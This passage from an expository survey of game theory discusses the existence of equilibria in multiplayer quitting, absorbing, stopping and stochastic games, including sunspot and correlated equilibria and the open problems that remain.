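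Small gains from deviating at each stage might still add up. Solan and Vieille prove that either the resulting profile is an approximate equilibrium or some player can quit alone and give everyone at least 1. In the second case, a stationary ε-equilibrium exists. Every quitting game that meets their assumptions therefore has a cyclic ε-equilibrium, although the cycle may have to be longer for smaller ε.

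### Exits that need several players

In December 2025, Solan and Vieille extended this method to many absorbing games with more than one way to continue. They consider positive recursive games, where every player earns 0 before absorption and a positive amount afterwards. Their condition concerns the action profiles after which play is certain to continue. Two such profiles are neighbours if they differ in only one player's action, and chains of neighbours form connected groups. A group is rectangular if it contains every combination of the actions that appear in it.

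In the fishery, play continues unless both boats overfish. The other three combinations of actions form one connected group. This group is not rectangular, because both of each boat's actions appear in it but the combination in which both overfish does not. In a quitting game, play continues only if everyone continues, so the only group contains one combination and is rectangular.

Solan and Vieille prove that a positive recursive absorbing game has a uniform equilibrium payoff if none of its groups is rectangular, that is, if every group has at least one profile with a joint exit, which no player can cause alone. Solan's conditions for three players require a player who exits alone to be indifferent about exiting, but they don't require this for joint exits.

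The proof again works backwards. Solan and Vieille scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and define a function f on payoff vectors. For each vector w, they consider a game with finitely many stages in which the players receive w if play has not exited by the end. This game has an approximate equilibrium in which play exits with positive probability and the payoffs are about f(w). Solan and Vieille apply f repeatedly, starting from (1, …, 1), and the players then play the corresponding blocks of stages in reverse order.

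The punishments still come from the discounted game. For each player, Solan and Vieille take the strategies the others use to hold that player to the discounted min-max value, and let λ tend to 0. The limit strategies also work as punishments under average reward. If the player's response leads to absorption, the player's payoff is a limit of discounted payoffs and is at most the min-max value. If play is never absorbed, the player earns 0, which is no higher than the min-max value because all payoffs after absorption are positive.

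This result does not cover quitting games, but a 2020 theorem covers some other games with a rectangular group. The theorem requires that at least two players have two or more ways to continue, that each player has exactly one action that always ends the game, and that every action profile either ends the game for certain or continues for certain. Quitting games are just outside this class because each player has only one way to continue.

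### Public signals and mediators

The existence of an equilibrium is easier to prove if the players receive signals from outside the game. In a sunspot equilibrium, everyone sees a new random number at each stage. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator may send each player a private recommendation, either once before play or at every stage.

A public coin toss simplifies the four-player quitting game. Suppose that the coin selects player 1 or player 2, who then quits with probability 1/3. If that player continues, another toss selects player 3 or player 4, who also quits with probability 1/3, and the cycle repeats. Before the first toss, the expected payoffs are (1.5, 1.5, 1, 1). If the coin selects player 2, they become

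1/3 · (4, 1, 0, 0) + 2/3 · (1, 1, 1.5, 1.5) = (2, 1, 1, 1).

Player 2 is indifferent, and nobody else can gain by quitting, because everyone expects a payoff of at least 1 and quitting never yields more than 1. At most one player may quit at each stage, and the coin makes this possible by deciding which partner goes first. *Quitting Games and Linear Complementarity Problems* (Solan and Solan, 2018) uses this construction for nearly the same payoffs.

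They prove that every quitting game has a sunspot ε-equilibrium. Their test uses only the payoffs from quitting alone, measured so that each player gets 0 from their own quitting. It also ignores players who could never accept quitting alone because it pays less than their min-max value. Let rⁱ be the payoff vector when player i quits alone. Given any continuation payoff q, they look for probabilities z₀, z₁, …, zₙ that add up to one and satisfy

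w = z₀q + z₁r¹ + … + zₙrⁿ,

where every entry of w is at least 0 and is exactly 0 for each player i with zᵢ > 0. Play then either reaches q or ends when one player quits, everyone expects at least as much as from quitting alone, and those who might quit are indifferent.

The matrix with columns r¹, …, rⁿ is a Q-matrix if the standard version of this problem, in which q has a positive weight, has a solution for every q. If it is a Q-matrix, Solan and Solan construct a sunspot ε-equilibrium in which at most one player may quit at each stage. If it is not, the game has an ordinary ε-equilibrium made up of a stationary profile and threats. The matrix for the three-player quitting game has determinant 7 and is a Q-matrix. No simple description of all Q-matrices is known, so it is unclear how many games the second result covers. *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting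 Absorbing Games*, by Munk and Solan, extends the sunspot result to two further classes of absorbing games.

Solan and Vieille proved in 2002 that every finite stochastic game has a uniform correlated equilibrium payoff if a mediator can send the players private recommendations at every stage. They use the Mertens–Neyman method to construct a strategy profile that gives every player a high enough payoff and makes deviations unprofitable if they are punished. This profile may require randomisation that the players cannot check, so the mediator randomises for them and tells each player what to do after every possible history. At the next stage, the mediator reveals all the previous recommendations, so everyone can immediately see who disobeyed.

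The mediator needs no information about the play. In positive recursive games, it can draw its signals from the same distribution at every stage, and in absorbing games it only needs to send each player one private message before play begins. A companion to Solan and Vieille's 2025 paper shows that public signals suffice in every positive recursive stochastic game, even with several non-absorbing states.

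### Randomness within the game

In a stopping game, the players observe new information over time and the payoffs from stopping may depend on it, so the game itself can provide public signals. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (November 2026) uses these signals in place of the outside device and proves that an ε-equilibrium exists for any number of players if the information still to come always contains enough randomness to generate a new uniformly distributed number.

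One fair coin toss per stage satisfies this condition, even if it has no effect on the payoffs. The players can wait for a block of tosses and use it in place of a sunspot. The condition fails if the probability of heads is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on at successive stages, because heads then has a positive probability of never appearing again. Quitting games provide no new information.

Three players do not need this randomness, because they can use a cycle. The paper leaves open whether every stopping game with more than three players has an ε-equilibrium. In continuous time, a 2005 example shows that even a three-player game may have no ε-equilibrium.

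Ashkenazi-Golan, Krasikov and colleagues (2026), in *The APS approach for undiscounted quitting games*, study which payoffs the players can reach. They adapt a recursive technique that Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti developed for repeated games in 1990. Their method describes equilibrium payoffs in terms of the payoffs that can follow them, and uses absorption paths to track gradual quitting. It covers approximate equilibria in which exactly one player randomises at any time, so it includes taking turns in the three-player game but not the four-player cycle, where two players randomise together.

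### Players who do not know exactly how patient they are

Neyman (2026) shows that the existence of a uniform equilibrium also has consequences for less patient players. Each player may weight the stages differently, as long as later stages never count more than earlier ones.

Neyman proves a theorem about finite games that have a uniform equilibrium payoff. For every ε > 0, finitely many neighbourhoods cover all possible combinations of time preferences. Each neighbourhood has a single strategy profile that is an ε-equilibrium throughout the neighbourhood and whose payoffs vary by at most ε within it. The theorem applies to all finite two-player games, three-player absorbing games and games with perfect information.

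The strategies may have to change abruptly between neighbourhoods, because a mixture of two equilibria need not be an equilibrium. Correlated equilibria avoid this problem because a mediator can choose between two of them by lottery. Every finite stochastic game therefore has approximate equilibria in which the mediator's private recommendations at each stage change gradually as time preferences change.

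For ordinary equilibria, the theorem depends on whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Neyman describes this as a foundational open problem, and it is still unsolved. Solan's three-player theorem allows only one non-absorbing state, and nobody has extended it to all three-player games. With four players, the question is open even for quitting games.

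Simon suspects that the general answer may be no. Existence is also unproven for two-player games with countably many states, and Simon expects a counterexample there. If one exists, adding players to a game with finitely many states might reproduce the same difficulties.
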